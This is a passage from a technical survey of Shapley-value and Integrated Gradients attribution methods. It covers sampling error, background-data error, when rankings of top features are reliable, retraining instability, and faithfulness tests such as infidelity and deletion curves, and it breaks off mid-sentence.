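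The attributions of the last three features add up to 0.272 in both rows, although the sampled value for feature 4 is more than twice the exact one. Permutation sampling always gives each separate part of a model its correct total, even without pairing. KernelSHAP does not guarantee this, and with 100 paired samples it gave feature 1 an attribution of −0.859.

### A stopping rule

Covert and Lee use standard errors to decide when to stop sampling. They stop when the largest standard error across features falls below a chosen fraction t of the difference between the largest and smallest attributions. They give t = 0.01 as an example.

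KernelSHAP's standard errors are harder to get than those of permutation sampling because each estimate comes from a regression on the whole sample. Covert and Lee divide the sample into batches, run a separate regression on each and measure how much the results vary. If a feature's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.4 across 20 batches of 500 subsets, the standard error of the estimate from all 10,000 subsets is about 0.4/√20, or 0.09.

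The same information predicts how long the calculation will take. If σ is the largest standard deviation for a single sample and R is the range of the attributions, the rule needs about

(σ / (t × R))²

samples. Take the earlier example in which the background data are (0, 0) and (2, 2), and the exact attributions are 1.5 and 2.5. Each ordering gives x₁ either 0 or 3, so σ is 1.5, and the range is 1. With t = 0.01, the rule needs 22,500 unpaired orderings. In Covert and Lee's experiments, the forecasts were too high at first but approached the true number as the samples accumulated.

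Dividing by the range makes the rule too strict when the attributions are nearly equal. With a baseline of (0, 0), both exact attributions are 3, so the range of the estimates comes only from sampling error. The standard error would have to fall below 1% of that range, which almost never happens with a reasonable number of unpaired orderings. The rule is too loose when one attribution is much larger than the rest. If the range is 100, the rule allows a standard error of 1, and a feature with an attribution of 0.5 has an interval from about −1.5 to 2.5. If that feature matters, the standard error needs a limit in the units of the model score.

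The batch method relies on KernelSHAP's standard error shrinking like 1/√M. Covert and Lee observed this in their experiments but couldn't prove it. Mayer and Wüthrich proved it, derived a formula for the size of the error, and showed that the error's distribution approaches a normal curve, which justifies the usual confidence intervals.

They checked the formula on a value function with four features,

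v(S) = exp(sum of βᵢ over the features in S) − 1,

where β is (−0.5, 0.1, 0.8, −0.2). Four features have only 16 subsets, so the exact Shapley values are easy to compute: −0.603, 0.119, 0.945 and −0.240. Mayer and Wüthrich then ran KernelSHAP 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes from 256 to 65,536. The spread of the results closely matched the formula even at 256, and pairing reduced it substantially. This is encouraging, but 256 draws cover the subsets of four features many times over. A model with 50 features may need a much larger sample before the formula becomes accurate.

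### Better samples for the same budget

A fair comparison of sampling methods gives each the same number of evaluations of v, since these usually take most of the computing time. Mayer and Wüthrich found that with ten features, a pair of orderings gave more accurate attributions than a pair of subsets in KernelSHAP. But the pair of orderings takes about 20 evaluations of v, compared with 2 for the pair of subsets. After adjusting for this, KernelSHAP was the better choice.

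Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP improves on KernelSHAP by choosing subsets based on their leverage scores, which measure how much influence each data point can have on a regression. They proved that a subset's leverage score is 1/C(n, |S|), so every subset size has the same total score. Leverage SHAP can therefore pick a size from 1 to n − 1 at random, then a random subset of that size. With ten features, 39% of KernelSHAP's draws are subsets of one or nine features, compared with 22% for Leverage SHAP. The regression then reweights the subsets to correct for the different probabilities.

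They tested the methods on tree models, for which they could compute exact Shapley values. The table shows each method's average squared error, as a percentage of the sum of the squared exact attributions, when it used ten values of v per feature. The second and third columns show the errors for the SHAP package's own versions. The datasets cover house prices, incomes, health and crime rates.

| Dataset | Basic KernelSHAP | SHAP's KernelSHAP | SHAP's permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP |
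|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 3.0% | 0.30% | 0.13% | 0.02% |
| Adult | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.42% |
| NHANES | 5.4% | 0.71% | 0.57% | 0.51% |
| Communities | 11.8% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 1.4% |

All four methods satisfy the sum rule, so checking the total would not have distinguished them. A squared error of 1.4% corresponds to a relative distance of about 12% between the estimated and exact attributions.

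Musco and Witter report that Leverage SHAP halves the squared error of the SHAP package's KernelSHAP on average, which reduces the typical distance from the exact values by about 30%. Most of the improvement over basic KernelSHAP comes from pairing each sampled subset with its complement. On the Communities data, pairing alone reduces the error from 11.8% to 2.6%, and better sampling then reduces it to 1.4%. The SHAP package already pairs its subsets, and it evaluates every subset of a given size when the budget allows.

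Leverage SHAP also has an error guarantee. If it samples a number of subsets roughly proportional to n log n + n/ε, its squared error is, with high probability, at most ε × γ times the sum of the squared Shapley values. Here γ measures how badly the best additive function fits v. It was mostly below 1 in the models where Musco and Witter could calculate it. Calculating γ requires all 2ⁿ subsets, so the guarantee is a good reason to choose the method, but users can't turn it into an error bar for their own explanation. The released software also fixes the number of subsets of each size, which the proof doesn't strictly cover.

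No method can guarantee a small percentage error for every feature with a manageable number of samples. Musco and Witter's example is a value function that is zero for every subset of the n features except one. Finding that subset could take 2ⁿ evaluations, and until then the estimator would report zero for every feature, with no variation. But the attributions it misses can be tiny. If the model has 30 features and the special subset contains 15 of them and has a value of 1, each attribution is smaller than one billionth in magnitude.

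When Musco and Witter first submitted their paper, KernelSHAP had no comparable guarantee for a finite sample. They report that Tyler Chen and colleagues supplied one in 2025, with a framework that covers both methods. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combines leverage scores with a formula that Guillermo Owen published in 1972. In Owen's formula, every other feature is present with probability q, and feature i's Shapley value is its average contribution as q runs from 0 to 1. For the product, x₁ contributes 6 if x₂ is present and 0 otherwise, so its expected contribution at a given q is 6q, which integrates to 3. Using only a few values of q adds integration error to the sampling error. Even without sampling error, the ten values 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 would give 3.3 instead of 3, the same error as in the ten-step calculation of Integrated Gradients.

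### Error from the background data

Sampling more orderings or subsets brings the estimate closer to the exact Shapley value for the chosen background data. If the background data are a small sample, that exact value can differ from the one for the full dataset.

Suppose half the rows in a large dataset are (0, 0) and half are (2, 2). The exact Shapley values for the product with each reference input, and their averages, are:

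| Reference | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

The exact attribution for a background set is the average of the exact attributions for its individual rows. With 100 random rows, x₁'s attribution therefore has a standard error of 1.5/√100 = 0.15, even if the program computes it exactly. Using 10,000 unpaired orderings would reduce the error from sampling orderings to 0.015 and give a 95% interval of about ±0.03. An interval that also covered the choice of background rows would be about ten times as wide. Paired orderings reduce the ordering error to zero, but the background error is still 0.15.

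The completeness gap doesn't reveal this error, because the reference value is the average score over the same 100 rows. If the sample contains 60 copies of (0, 0), the attributions are 1.8 and 2.6. They add up to 4.4, which is exactly the difference between 6 and that sample's average score of 1.6.

Chen and colleagues' bound accounts for errors in the value function. If every v(S) is off by at most ε, each difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is off by at most 2ε, and so is the Shapley value. Sampling more orderings doesn't reduce this error, which adds to the sampling error.

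Musco and Witter tested a related problem by adding random noise to v(S). Leverage SHAP remained the most accurate method at low and moderate noise levels. However, independent noise tends to average out over many subsets, whereas a background set with too many copies of (0, 0) affects them all consistently. The experiment is therefore little help in deciding how large a background set should be.

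One solution is to draw a new reference row for each ordering instead of averaging over a fixed set. In the example, the standard deviation of x₁'s contribution rises from 1.5 to 2.6, but each value of v takes one prediction instead of 100. The program can then run 100 orderings, each with its own reference row, in the computing time of one ordering with 100 background rows. This gives a standard error of 0.26, which includes the variation from sampling both the orderings and the rows.

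Covert and Lee developed a version of KernelSHAP along these lines for two methods that explain a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. It draws a random data point with each subset and uses the full dataset only to compute v(∅) and v(all) for the sum constraint. This was much faster than averaging over the dataset for every subset, which was too slow to run to convergence.

### What repeated runs can reveal

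If the software doesn't report standard errors, users can estimate them by repeating the calculation with different random seeds, the numbers that determine which samples the program draws. The standard deviation of an attribution across the runs estimates the error of a single run. Averaging ten runs reduces that error by a factor of about three, so reporting the average is better than picking one run.

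If repeated runs use the same background data, their estimates vary only because of the orderings or subsets sampled. If each run also draws new background rows, the variation includes error from both sources. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.08 with a fixed background and 0.17 with a new one each time. Because variances add, the choice of background rows contributes a standard deviation of about √(0.17² − 0.08²) = 0.15. Drawing more background rows would then reduce the error more than drawing more subsets.

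Runs can also agree because they share the same error. For example, the SHAP package's KernelSHAP can apply a penalty that pushes small attributions to zero, so every run might give zero for a feature with a small but real effect. Reusing a seed makes the results reproducible, but it removes the variation between runs that would reveal the sampling error.

### Why TreeSHAP doesn't need to sample

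TreeSHAP, the algorithm behind TreeExplainer, computes exact Shapley values for its value function by using the structure of decision trees. A tree predicts by sending the input through a series of tests to a leaf, which holds the predicted value. Only the features tested on the way to a leaf affect whether the input reaches it, so the algorithm doesn't need to go through the subsets of the other features.

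With a single reference input, each test on the way to a leaf falls into one of four cases. If the input and the reference both pass, the feature doesn't matter for this leaf. If only the input passes, the feature has to be present for a hybrid input to reach the leaf, and if only the reference passes, it has to be absent. If neither passes, no hybrid input can reach the leaf. (When a path tests the same feature more than once, the algorithm treats those tests as one.)

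Suppose p features have to be present and q have to be absent. A feature that has to be present completes the requirements if it arrives after the other p − 1 but before all q. The fraction of orderings in which this happens is

(p − 1)! × q! / (p + q)!,

so the feature gets this fraction of the leaf's value. A similar formula gives the negative share of each feature that has to be absent. For example, suppose a leaf adds $30,000 to a predicted loan limit if income is above $50,000 and debts are below $10,000. If the applicant passes both tests and the reference passes neither, each feature gets half of the $30,000. If the applicant passes only the income test and the reference passes only the debt test, income gets $15,000 and debts get −$15,000. Adding up these amounts over all the leaves and trees, then averaging over the reference inputs, gives the exact Shapley values apart from rounding.

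TreeSHAP can still have background error if the reference inputs are a small sample. Its default setting needs no background set but uses a different value function from the sampling methods. Mayer and Wüthrich point out that TreeSHAP and the sampling methods therefore usually give different results for the same model. TreeSHAP can measure KernelSHAP's sampling error only if both use the same background data and the interventional value function. Otherwise, their results will still differ however many subsets KernelSHAP draws.

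## When do these errors change which features rank highest?

Many people who use attributions look only at the highest-ranked features. A lender might report the three features that counted most against an applicant, and a biologist might choose the ten highest-ranked genes for further experiments. Errors change these selections only if they are large compared with the differences between the features' attributions.

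### How far apart two features need to be

Suppose every computed attribution is within ε of its exact value. If ε is 0.05 and a feature's computed attribution is 0.30, its exact attribution is at least 0.25. A second feature with a computed attribution of 0.18 has an exact one of at most 0.23, so the first feature really does rank higher. In general, the exact difference between features i and j is at least

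(aᵢ − aⱼ) − 2ε,

so their order is certain if the computed attributions differ by more than 2ε. With a smaller difference, the order may still be right, but the error limit doesn't guarantee it. The difference between two features next to each other in the ranking is the ranking margin. The same rule works for rankings by absolute value, because taking absolute values never makes an error larger.

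The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which one attribution is too high by ε and the other too low by ε. Errors that are the same for both features don't change their ranking. For example, with ten steps, the right-hand rule gave 3.3 and 3.3 for the product x₁·x₂ instead of 3 and 3, so the features still tied. But in a sampled SHAP explanation with two features, the errors are always equal and opposite, so the error in the difference between the attributions is twice the error in either one.

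### What the completeness gap can settle

The completeness gap can't be used as ε because it is the sum of the errors, which doesn't limit the size of any one of them. This is why the ranking could be wrong in an earlier example where the gap was zero.

The gap is more useful if all the errors have the same sign, because they can't cancel. In that case, neither a single error nor the difference between two errors can be larger than the size of the gap, |δ|, so any two features whose attributions differ by more than |δ| are in the right order.

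Suppose features A, B and C have computed attributions of 0.30, 0.26 and 0.05. They add up to 0.61, but the score changed by 0.71, so 0.10 (14%) of the change is missing.

| Exact attributions if... | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| the missing 0.10 belongs to A | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| the missing 0.10 belongs to B | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| the missing 0.10 belongs to C | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| errors cancel | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

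If all of the missing amount belongs to B, the top two features swap places. C can't enter the top two, because even with the whole 0.10 it reaches only 0.15. In the last row, which drops the assumption, A's computed attribution was too high by 0.20 and C's was too low by 0.30, so the gap is the same but C ranks first.

As long as the errors don't cancel, a gap below 0.04 would be enough to show which of A and B ranks higher. Since 0.04 is 5.6% of the change in score, the common 5% limit would be strict enough here, but it would be too loose if A and B were only 0.02 apart.

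It is usually hard to know whether errors cancel. The right-hand rule overestimates both attributions for the product with a zero baseline, so those errors don't cancel. Errors in KernelSHAP and permutation sampling always cancel because the attributions always add up to the right total.

### A stable set or a stable order

In the example, we know which two features rank highest (if errors don't cancel) but not which of them is first. Whether the set of the top k features is right depends only on the margin between the features ranked k and k+1. Whether their order is also right depends on the margins between each of the top k features and the next one down.

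Whether the top k features are a reliable set therefore depends on k. A and B are reliably the top two, but either could rank first. If the attributions drop sharply after some feature, ending the list there gives a more stable set than always reporting three or five features.

Chen and colleagues calculate how many orderings permutation sampling needs to find the right top-K set. Let Δ be the exact margin between places K and K + 1. By the 2ε rule, the set is right if every error is below Δ/2. Chen and colleagues' error limit from the previous section has two parts, one for the sampled orderings and one for errors in the value function. Requiring their sum to be below Δ/2 and solving for the number of orderings M gives

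M ≥ 8B² ln(2n/δ) / (Δ − 4ε_v)².

Here v always lies between 0 and B, n is the number of features, δ is the accepted probability of failure (not the completeness gap), and ε_v is the largest error in v. The paper ranks sentences instead of input features, but the proof is the same for both.

Suppose the example's margins occur at the top of a list of thirty features, with 0.04 between the first and second features and 0.21 between the second and third. If v is exact and lies between 0 and 1, finding the top two with 95% confidence takes about 1,290 orderings. Finding the top feature takes about 35,500, because its margin is about five times smaller and the number of orderings grows with the inverse square of the margin. If v could be off by 0.01, the top two would need about 1,960 orderings, and no number of orderings would guarantee the top feature, because the formula requires Δ to be larger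 than 4ε_v and both are now 0.04.

The formula is mainly useful for planning, since nobody knows the exact margin in advance. It is also conservative, because the error limit it uses is conservative. With 50 orderings and ten sentences, it would guarantee the top set only if the margin were at least 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Testing a SHAP ranking

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, replace the worst case with the variation in the samples. The natural way to check first place is to divide the lead over the runner-up by its standard error. But a feature may have come first because its sampling error happened to be positive, so an ordinary test would confirm too many winners. Goldwasser and Hooker use a test that takes into account that the data also picked the winner. When the runner-up is the hardest feature to rule out, it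 reduces to

(a₁ − a₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) > 1.96

for a 5% error rate, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two attributions. An ordinary one-sided test would require only 1.64.

To check the order of the features, the procedure tests the first against all the others, then the second against all those below it, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The result is the number of places it could verify. To check only which features belong in the top k, regardless of their order, the user fixes k in advance, and the procedure tests each of the top k features against each feature outside the set.

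Settling an order can take far fewer samples than pinning down the attributions. Take the earlier example with background data (0, 0) and (2, 2), where the exact attributions are 1.5 and 2.5 and the samples for each feature have a standard deviation of 1.5. If the program samples separately for each feature, the number of samples it needs per feature is about

(1.96 / (aᵢ − aⱼ))² × (σᵢ² + σⱼ²) = 3.84 × 4.5 ≈ 17.3,

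where σᵢ and σⱼ are the standard deviations of single samples. Eighteen samples per feature should therefore be about enough, whereas Covert and Lee's stopping rule needed 22,500 orderings to estimate the same two attributions to within its 1% limit. Eighteen is a bare minimum, because the observed difference will fall short of its expected value about half the time. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a margin of, say, 10%.

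The test assumes that the estimates are unbiased, roughly normal and independent, with known variances. The estimates are not independent if the program uses the same orderings for every feature. In this example, x₂'s contribution is 4 more than x₁'s in one ordering and 2 less in the other. Sharing the orderings therefore makes the variance of the difference 9 instead of 4.5, so the program needs about 35 orderings. This effect is usually weaker with more features, and the test remained reliable for KernelSHAP in Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments, which had 12 to 30 features. With only a few features, calculating the standard error of the difference directly from the orderings is safer.

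Tests of the procedures used neural networks trained on five datasets, with 30 inputs from each. Two SHAP estimators were each run 50 times on every input, and the most common ranking was treated as correct. With the limit set at 5%, the highest error rate for any input was 4%.

This rate is low partly because the procedure often gives no verdict, and those cases count as having no error. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, it failed to verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. It verified a median of one place in the ranking per input.

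If a ranking fails the test, it is tempting to draw more samples and test again. Doing this repeatedly raises the error rate, because each test is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two ways around this:

- StableSHAP discards the samples for the two features whose order is unclear and draws larger new ones. It therefore spends most of its effort on close contests. In one income prediction, marital status led by so much that StableSHAP never went beyond its first 100 samples for that feature.
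- SPRT-SHAP keeps all its samples and uses a stricter test that stays valid however often the program applies it. It works with KernelSHAP but often runs out of samples before reaching a verdict. Across ten combinations of dataset and error limit, it could verify a top-five set in all ten but a top-five order in only one.

### How often the leading features change

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much rankings vary at a typical budget. For each input, they ran KernelSHAP five times on the same model, each time with a new random sample of 100 background rows, which gives ten pairs of runs to compare. The table shows how often two runs disagreed for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. Of the five model types, it had the highest top-three disagreement.

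| Dataset | Features | Different top feature | Different top-three set |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 5.9% | 30% |
| ACS Income | 8 | not reported | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 42.9% | 49% |

On Give Me Some Credit, where the model predicts whether a borrower will fall seriously behind on payments, the five runs did not all agree on the top feature for 68% of borrowers. On German Credit, the top feature was fairly stable, but larger sets of top features were less stable. Averaged over four ways of choosing the background rows, two runs disagreed on the top two features 14% of the time, the top three 26%, the top four 36% and the top five 46%.

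The attributions themselves changed very little. On Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues compared these explanations with ones that used all 36,000 training rows as background. The average Euclidean distance between the two sets of attributions was between 0.006 and 0.010, depending on the type of model, where the model score is a probability from 0 to 1. If the distance is d, the errors of any two features can differ by at most √2 × d, so an explanation that is off by 0.010 can reorder only features whose attributions are within about 0.014 of each other.

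This suggests that the leading features on this dataset often have nearly equal attributions. Hwang and colleagues propose the same cause, although they didn't measure the gaps between attributions within individual explanations. They also found that a confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. On Give Me Some Credit, rankings for confident predictions were sometimes less stable than those for uncertain ones.

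The disagreement on Give Me Some Credit should come almost entirely from the choice of background rows. KernelSHAP's budget was large enough to evaluate all 1,024 subsets of the ten features, so the attributions for any one set of 100 rows were essentially exact. A ranking test that measured only the error from sampling subsets would have verified the ranking, even though another 100 rows might have produced a different one. On German Credit, which has 65,536 subsets, both the background rows and the sampled subsets can contribute to the disagreement, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

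Using 1,600 background rows instead of 100 lowered the top-three disagreement on Give Me Some Credit from 49% to 19%. Sixteen times as many rows should reduce the background error to about a quarter, but the disagreement fell by less because features separated by very small margins still swapped ranks.

Repeated runs can also agree on the wrong ranking. When Hwang and colleagues summarised the training data with 100 cluster centres instead of random rows, the runs agreed much more closely. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the resulting top-three sets differed from those based on the full training data, compared with 6% for random rows. Cluster centres change the background data and therefore the exact Shapley values, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that the ranking is right for the original data.

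They also describe one German Credit applicant whom the model rated 94% likely to be a bad risk. Over the five runs, the number of existing credits ranked from second to eleventh, with attributions from 0.004 to 0.084. No feature made the top three in more than three of the runs. A bank that ran SHAP once could have given this applicant very different reasons depending on the random seed. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features each made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

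### Why some rankings settle quickly

In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) found that even a very rough approximation hardly changed a ranking. Their method estimates how much a concept people recognise, such as "striped", contributes to an image classifier's score for a class such as "zebra". It applies Integrated Gradients to the outputs of a layer inside the network, then adds up the attributions that match the concept. They tested five concept-class pairs on three networks, using 200 images per pair and seven layers per network.

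Using 20 steps instead of 300 changed the concept attributions by less than 0.002 on average for every network, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was above 0.998. On InceptionV3, using 20 steps cut the computing time for one pair from almost 24 minutes to about three and a half.

The correlation appears to compare rankings of the 200 images by how much the concept matters in each. It doesn't directly test whether "striped" would still rank above another concept within a single image. The small average error suggests that it would, unless the two concepts' attributions differed by only a few thousandths.

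By contrast, when Swain and Singhi measured pixel attributions on the same type of network, 16 steps left a completeness gap of 71%. Several features of Visual-TCAV probably help. It adds up attributions over many positions and channels, so some of the errors average out. Its path starts inside the network, so fewer layers can change the slopes. It also keeps only the positive attributions and rescales them to a fixed total, which removes any error that multiplies them all by the same factor. The 200 different photographs are also likely to contain the concept to very different degrees, so most of the margins are large compared with the errors.

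What matters in all of these cases is the size of the margin relative to the error in the difference. Suppose this error follows a normal curve with standard deviation s, and the exact margin between two features is m. The chance that two independent runs put them in different orders is then:

| m/s | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.3% |

If the attributions of A and B differ by 0.04 and the error in that difference is also 0.04, two runs would disagree on which feature ranks higher about a quarter of the time. Reducing the error to 0.02 takes about four times as many samples and lowers the disagreement to 4.4%. If the exact attributions are equal, more sampling never helps, and reporting a tie is more informative.

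### When retraining changes the ranking

More samples or steps also don't help if the ranking changes because the model has changed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study the effect of retraining the same kind of model with a different random seed. Their example is a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. These features are strongly correlated, so one model may rely mainly on income and another, equally accurate, mainly on the ratio.

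Their theorem concerns three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful if it ranks one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair of features without ties. (This has nothing to do with attributions adding up.)

The theorem assumes that for every pair of features in a correlated group, some model gives the first a higher attribution and some other model gives the second a higher one. A complete ranking has to put one of the two first, say income ahead of debt ratio, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for every model. The ranking is then not faithful for a model that relies more on the debt ratio, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once.

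Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but there was little doubt about its logic. The theorem nearly restates its assumption, so its practical importance depends on how often retraining reverses the order of a pair of features.

If swapping two features leaves the data's distribution unchanged and the training algorithm favors neither, each is equally likely to rank higher. Ignoring ties, two retrained models then rank them in opposite orders half the time, which is the highest possible rate. Caraker and colleagues observed a rate of 48% on a breast cancer dataset. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that changed with retraining.

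Two correlated features can still keep the same order across retrained models. For example, if income predicts defaults much better than the debt ratio does, income may rank higher in nearly every model. The table above applies here too, with m as the average difference between the two features' attributions across retrained models and s as the standard deviation of that difference. Retraining also can't change the order if training is deterministic and always produces the same model.

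A large margin between features in one model doesn't guarantee that their ranking will stay the same after retraining. Caraker and colleagues trained boosted trees with a single split each on groups of features with a correlation of 0.9. Within a group, the model split on one feature about twice as often as on the others. They use the number of splits as a rough measure of importance, so an exact explanation of such a model would probably show that feature clearly ahead. Retraining with a different seed could put a different feature ahead by just as much.

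To get a more stable ranking, they propose averaging each feature's importance over many retrained models, a method they call DASH. Here importance is the average size of a feature's SHAP values over a test set, not its attribution for a single prediction. The number of models required is about

2.71 × s²/m²,

which gives the right order about 95% of the time if the differences follow a normal curve. If the average difference is half its standard deviation, 11 models are enough. If it is a tenth, it takes 271, and for interchangeable features no number is enough. DASH then reports a tie, giving up the requirement to rank every pair.

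Hwang and colleagues compared how much the rankings changed when they retrained the model with a new seed and when they reran SHAP with different background rows. On the two smaller datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, changing the seed generally had the larger effect. On ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit, which have about 45,000 rows each, changing the background rows did. One likely reason is that models trained on more data differ less from one another.

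Which variation matters depends on what the attributions are for. A scientist who wants to know which genes predict a disease should check whether the ranking stays similar when the model is retrained, because ranking first in only half the models is weak evidence that a gene predicts the disease. A bank explaining why it rejected an applicant needs attributions for the model it used. Averaging over other models could give high attributions to features that the bank's model barely relied on, so the bank should instead reduce the sampling and background errors for that one model.

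## Which tests show whether attributions match the model's behaviour?

Once the bank has made the sampling and background errors negligible, its SHAP values are close to exact and the applicant's reasons no longer depend on the random seed. The values may still be unfaithful, meaning that they are a poor guide to how the score responds when features change or disappear. Most tests of faithfulness remove some features and check whether the score falls in line with the attributions. Others scramble the model and check whether the attributions change.

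### Removing features in groups

Ancona and colleagues define a property called sensitivity-n. Attributions have it if, for every group S of n features, the group's attributions add up to the drop in score when those features go to their baseline values:

Σ aᵢ (over the features in S) = F(x) − F(x with S removed)

When n is the total number of features, the only group contains every feature, and removing it leaves the baseline, so the equation becomes completeness. Yang and colleagues infer from completeness that their method, IDGI, satisfies "Sensitivity-N", but this is true only if N is the total number of features.

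For the product x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) with a zero baseline, the exact attributions are 3 and 3. They pass for n = 2 but fail for n = 1, because removing either feature alone lowers the score by 6. Occlusion removes one feature at a time and uses the drop in score as that feature's attribution. It gives 6 and 6, which pass for n = 1 but fail for n = 2.

Attributions can pass for every n only if removal effects are additive. Passing for n = 1 means that each attribution equals the drop from removing that feature alone. Passing for larger n then means that the drop from removing any group is the sum of the drops from removing each of its features alone.

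Integrated Gradients can pass sensitivity-n for every n even when the model isn't linear. For x₁² + x₂ with a zero baseline, removing x₁ lowers the score by x₁² whether or not x₂ is present, so Integrated Gradients passes for both values of n. Ancona and colleagues require linearity because their theorem is about when all the methods they examine pass, including gradient times input, which would give x₁ twice the right amount in this example.

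Real networks fail the exact test, so the paper measures how closely a group's summed attributions track the drop in score when the group is removed. For each input, it draws 100 random groups of n features and calculates the Pearson correlation between the two quantities. It averages this over 1,000 inputs and repeats it for values of n from one to about 80% of the features. Occlusion did best for very small groups, but its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. The paper recommends Integrated Gradients for capturing the joint effects of many features. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, every method had a correlation close to 1 for almost every n, because each word contributed nearly independently of the others. On Inception-v3, Integrated Gradients and the other gradient-based methods often gave pixels the wrong sign.

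The correlation is a weaker test than the equation because, for a fixed n, it stays the same if every attribution doubles or if the same amount is added to each. It can also depend heavily on n. Adding a third feature to the running example gives F = x₁·x₂ + x₃. With input (2, 3, 1) and a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give attributions of exactly 3, 3 and 1.

| Features removed | Sum of attributions | Drop in score |
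|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 6 |
| x₂ | 3 | 6 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 6 | 6 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 4 | 7 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 4 | 7 |
| All three | 7 | 7 |

The correlation is 1 for n = 1 and −1 for n = 2, so anyone who reports this measure should show it for a range of group sizes. For images, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) proposes removing random segments instead of random pixels, which leaves far fewer possible groups to sample from.

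### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace the correlation with a squared error and allow changes other than removal. Their measure is

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (F(x) − F(x − I)))²]

Here I is a random change subtracted from the input, E is the average over such changes, and φ lists the attributions per unit of change. For Integrated Gradients or SHAP values computed with a single baseline, φ is each attribution divided by the feature's distance from the baseline. The product φ·I is the predicted drop in score, and lower infidelity is better.

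For the product of two features, φ is (1.5, 1). Removing x₁ means I = (2, 0), so the predicted drop is 3, the actual drop is 6 and the squared error is 9. Removing x₂ also gives a squared error of 9, and removing both gives 0. The infidelity of these attributions is therefore 0 if the test always removes both features, 9 if it always removes just one, and 6 if all three removals are equally likely.

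Yeh and colleagues prove that each of several familiar methods is the best possible for some choice of changes. The first four rows of the table apply their results to the product, with φ converted back to ordinary attributions. The last row is a new calculation.

| Change to the input | Attributions with the lowest infidelity | For the product |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all features | Any that satisfy completeness | Any pair that sums to 6 |
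| Remove one feature | Occlusion | 6 and 6 |
| Change one feature slightly | Gradient times input | 6 and 6 |
| Remove groups, with KernelSHAP's weights | Shapley values | 3 and 3 |
| Remove x₁, x₂ or both, equally often | No standard method | 4 and 4 |

In the last row, attributions of 4 and 4 have an infidelity of 4, compared with 6 for the exact Integrated Gradients attributions. But attributions of 4 and 4 add up to 8 instead of 6, so minimising infidelity can break the sum rule. A claim that one method has lower infidelity than another means little without a description of the input changes used to measure it.

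One experiment used two models whose reliance on the input was known. Each image had a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. The researchers trained one model to rely on the picture and another on the caption, and checked this by giving the models each half alone. Sixteen people then looked at explanations and guessed which half a model used. They were right 53% of the time with Integrated Gradients, 47% with plain gradients, 50% with smoothed gradients, and 88% with attributions chosen to minimise infidelity when removing either half of the image.

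Each method received only 32 answers, so the first three results differ by one answer each and are no better than guessing. The fourth method had an advantage because its attributions described the effect of removing each half, which was exactly what the participants had to judge. The experiment is good evidence for matching the perturbation to the question, but weaker evidence for infidelity as a general measure of quality.

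### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses two tests that need only a ranking of the pixels. The deletion test removes pixels from an image, highest-ranked first, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts with a heavily blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good ranking gives a large area.

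*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) gives a deletion area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross, and interprets this to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be deleted before the classifier stops recognising the bird. That interpretation is exact only if the probability stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0. A steady decline from 1 that reaches 0 after 54% of the pixels are deleted has the same area.

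The two tests can also favour different rankings. The table shows the results of both for the three-feature function, with absent features set to zero. The areas are calculated using straight lines between the scores.

| Order | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 7, 1, 1, 0 | 1.83 | 0, 0, 6, 7 | 3.17 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 7, 1, 0, 0 | 1.50 | 0, 0, 1, 7 | 1.50 |
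| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 7, 6, 0, 0 | 3.17 | 0, 1, 1, 7 | 1.83 |

The second order is the best possible for deletion but the worst for insertion. Once x₁ is removed, x₂ no longer affects the score, so removing x₃ next gives a better deletion result even though x₃ has a smaller attribution than x₂. During insertion, adding x₁ has no effect on the score until x₂ is also present. A ranking therefore does well on deletion if it starts with one feature from each group that works together, and on insertion if it completes a group early.

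### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text

For text, the corresponding tests often evaluate a single set of words. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of language datasets for tasks such as judging sentiment and answering questions, popularised two measures. If R is the set of selected words, often the k words with the highest attributions, then

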